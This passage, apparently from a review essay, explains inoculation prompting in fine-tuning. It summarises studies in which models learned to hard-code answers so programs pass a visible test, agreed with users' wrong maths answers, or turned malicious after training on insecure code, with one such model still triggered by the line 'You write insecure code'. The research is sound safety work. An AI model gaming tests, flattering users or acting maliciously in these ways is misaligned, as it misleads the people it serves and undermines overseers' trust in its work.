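$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z}=1-p .$$

Suppose a Spanish word has a probability of 1% without the instruction and 99% with it. Adding the instruction reduces the push from 0.99 to 0.01, so the model learns almost nothing about speaking Spanish.

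Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), also in a paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, applied the method to cheating. They trained a model on programs that passed the one visible test by hard-coding its answer and would fail on anything else. When the training prompts included an instruction asking for such programs, the model later wrote more correct programs and cheated less than a model trained on the same examples without the instruction. Two of the four instructions left the model better at programming than it was before training. Unrelated instructions worked much worse, so the instruction's content mattered more clearly here than in the experiment with the boxes.

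The idea also explains an earlier finding that models fine-tuned on insecure code can become malicious in general, but much less so if the user in the examples wants the code for teaching. Tan and colleagues argue that the educational request works as an inoculation because it gives an innocent explanation for the code. Kutasov and colleagues did the reverse, placing an instruction to be ruthless before examples of good behaviour. They report that this reduced misbehaviour more, because the examples had to overcome the instruction.

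The wording can matter a great deal. In one test, Wichers and colleagues tried to stop a model from agreeing with users' wrong answers to maths problems. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. The best instructions were usually those that produced the unwanted behaviour before training. That is a problem for serious prohibitions, because a model with some safety training may refuse instructions to break them. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that such instructions often failed to bring out the behaviour they described, such as giving bad medical advice. Asking the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor" brought out more general misbehaviour.

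Inoculation doesn't erase what a model learned from the examples. Tan and colleagues' inoculated models behaved normally under ordinary instructions. But some of those trained on insecure code still gave malicious answers on other subjects when told "You write insecure code", a sentence that had not appeared in training and isn't a request for malice.
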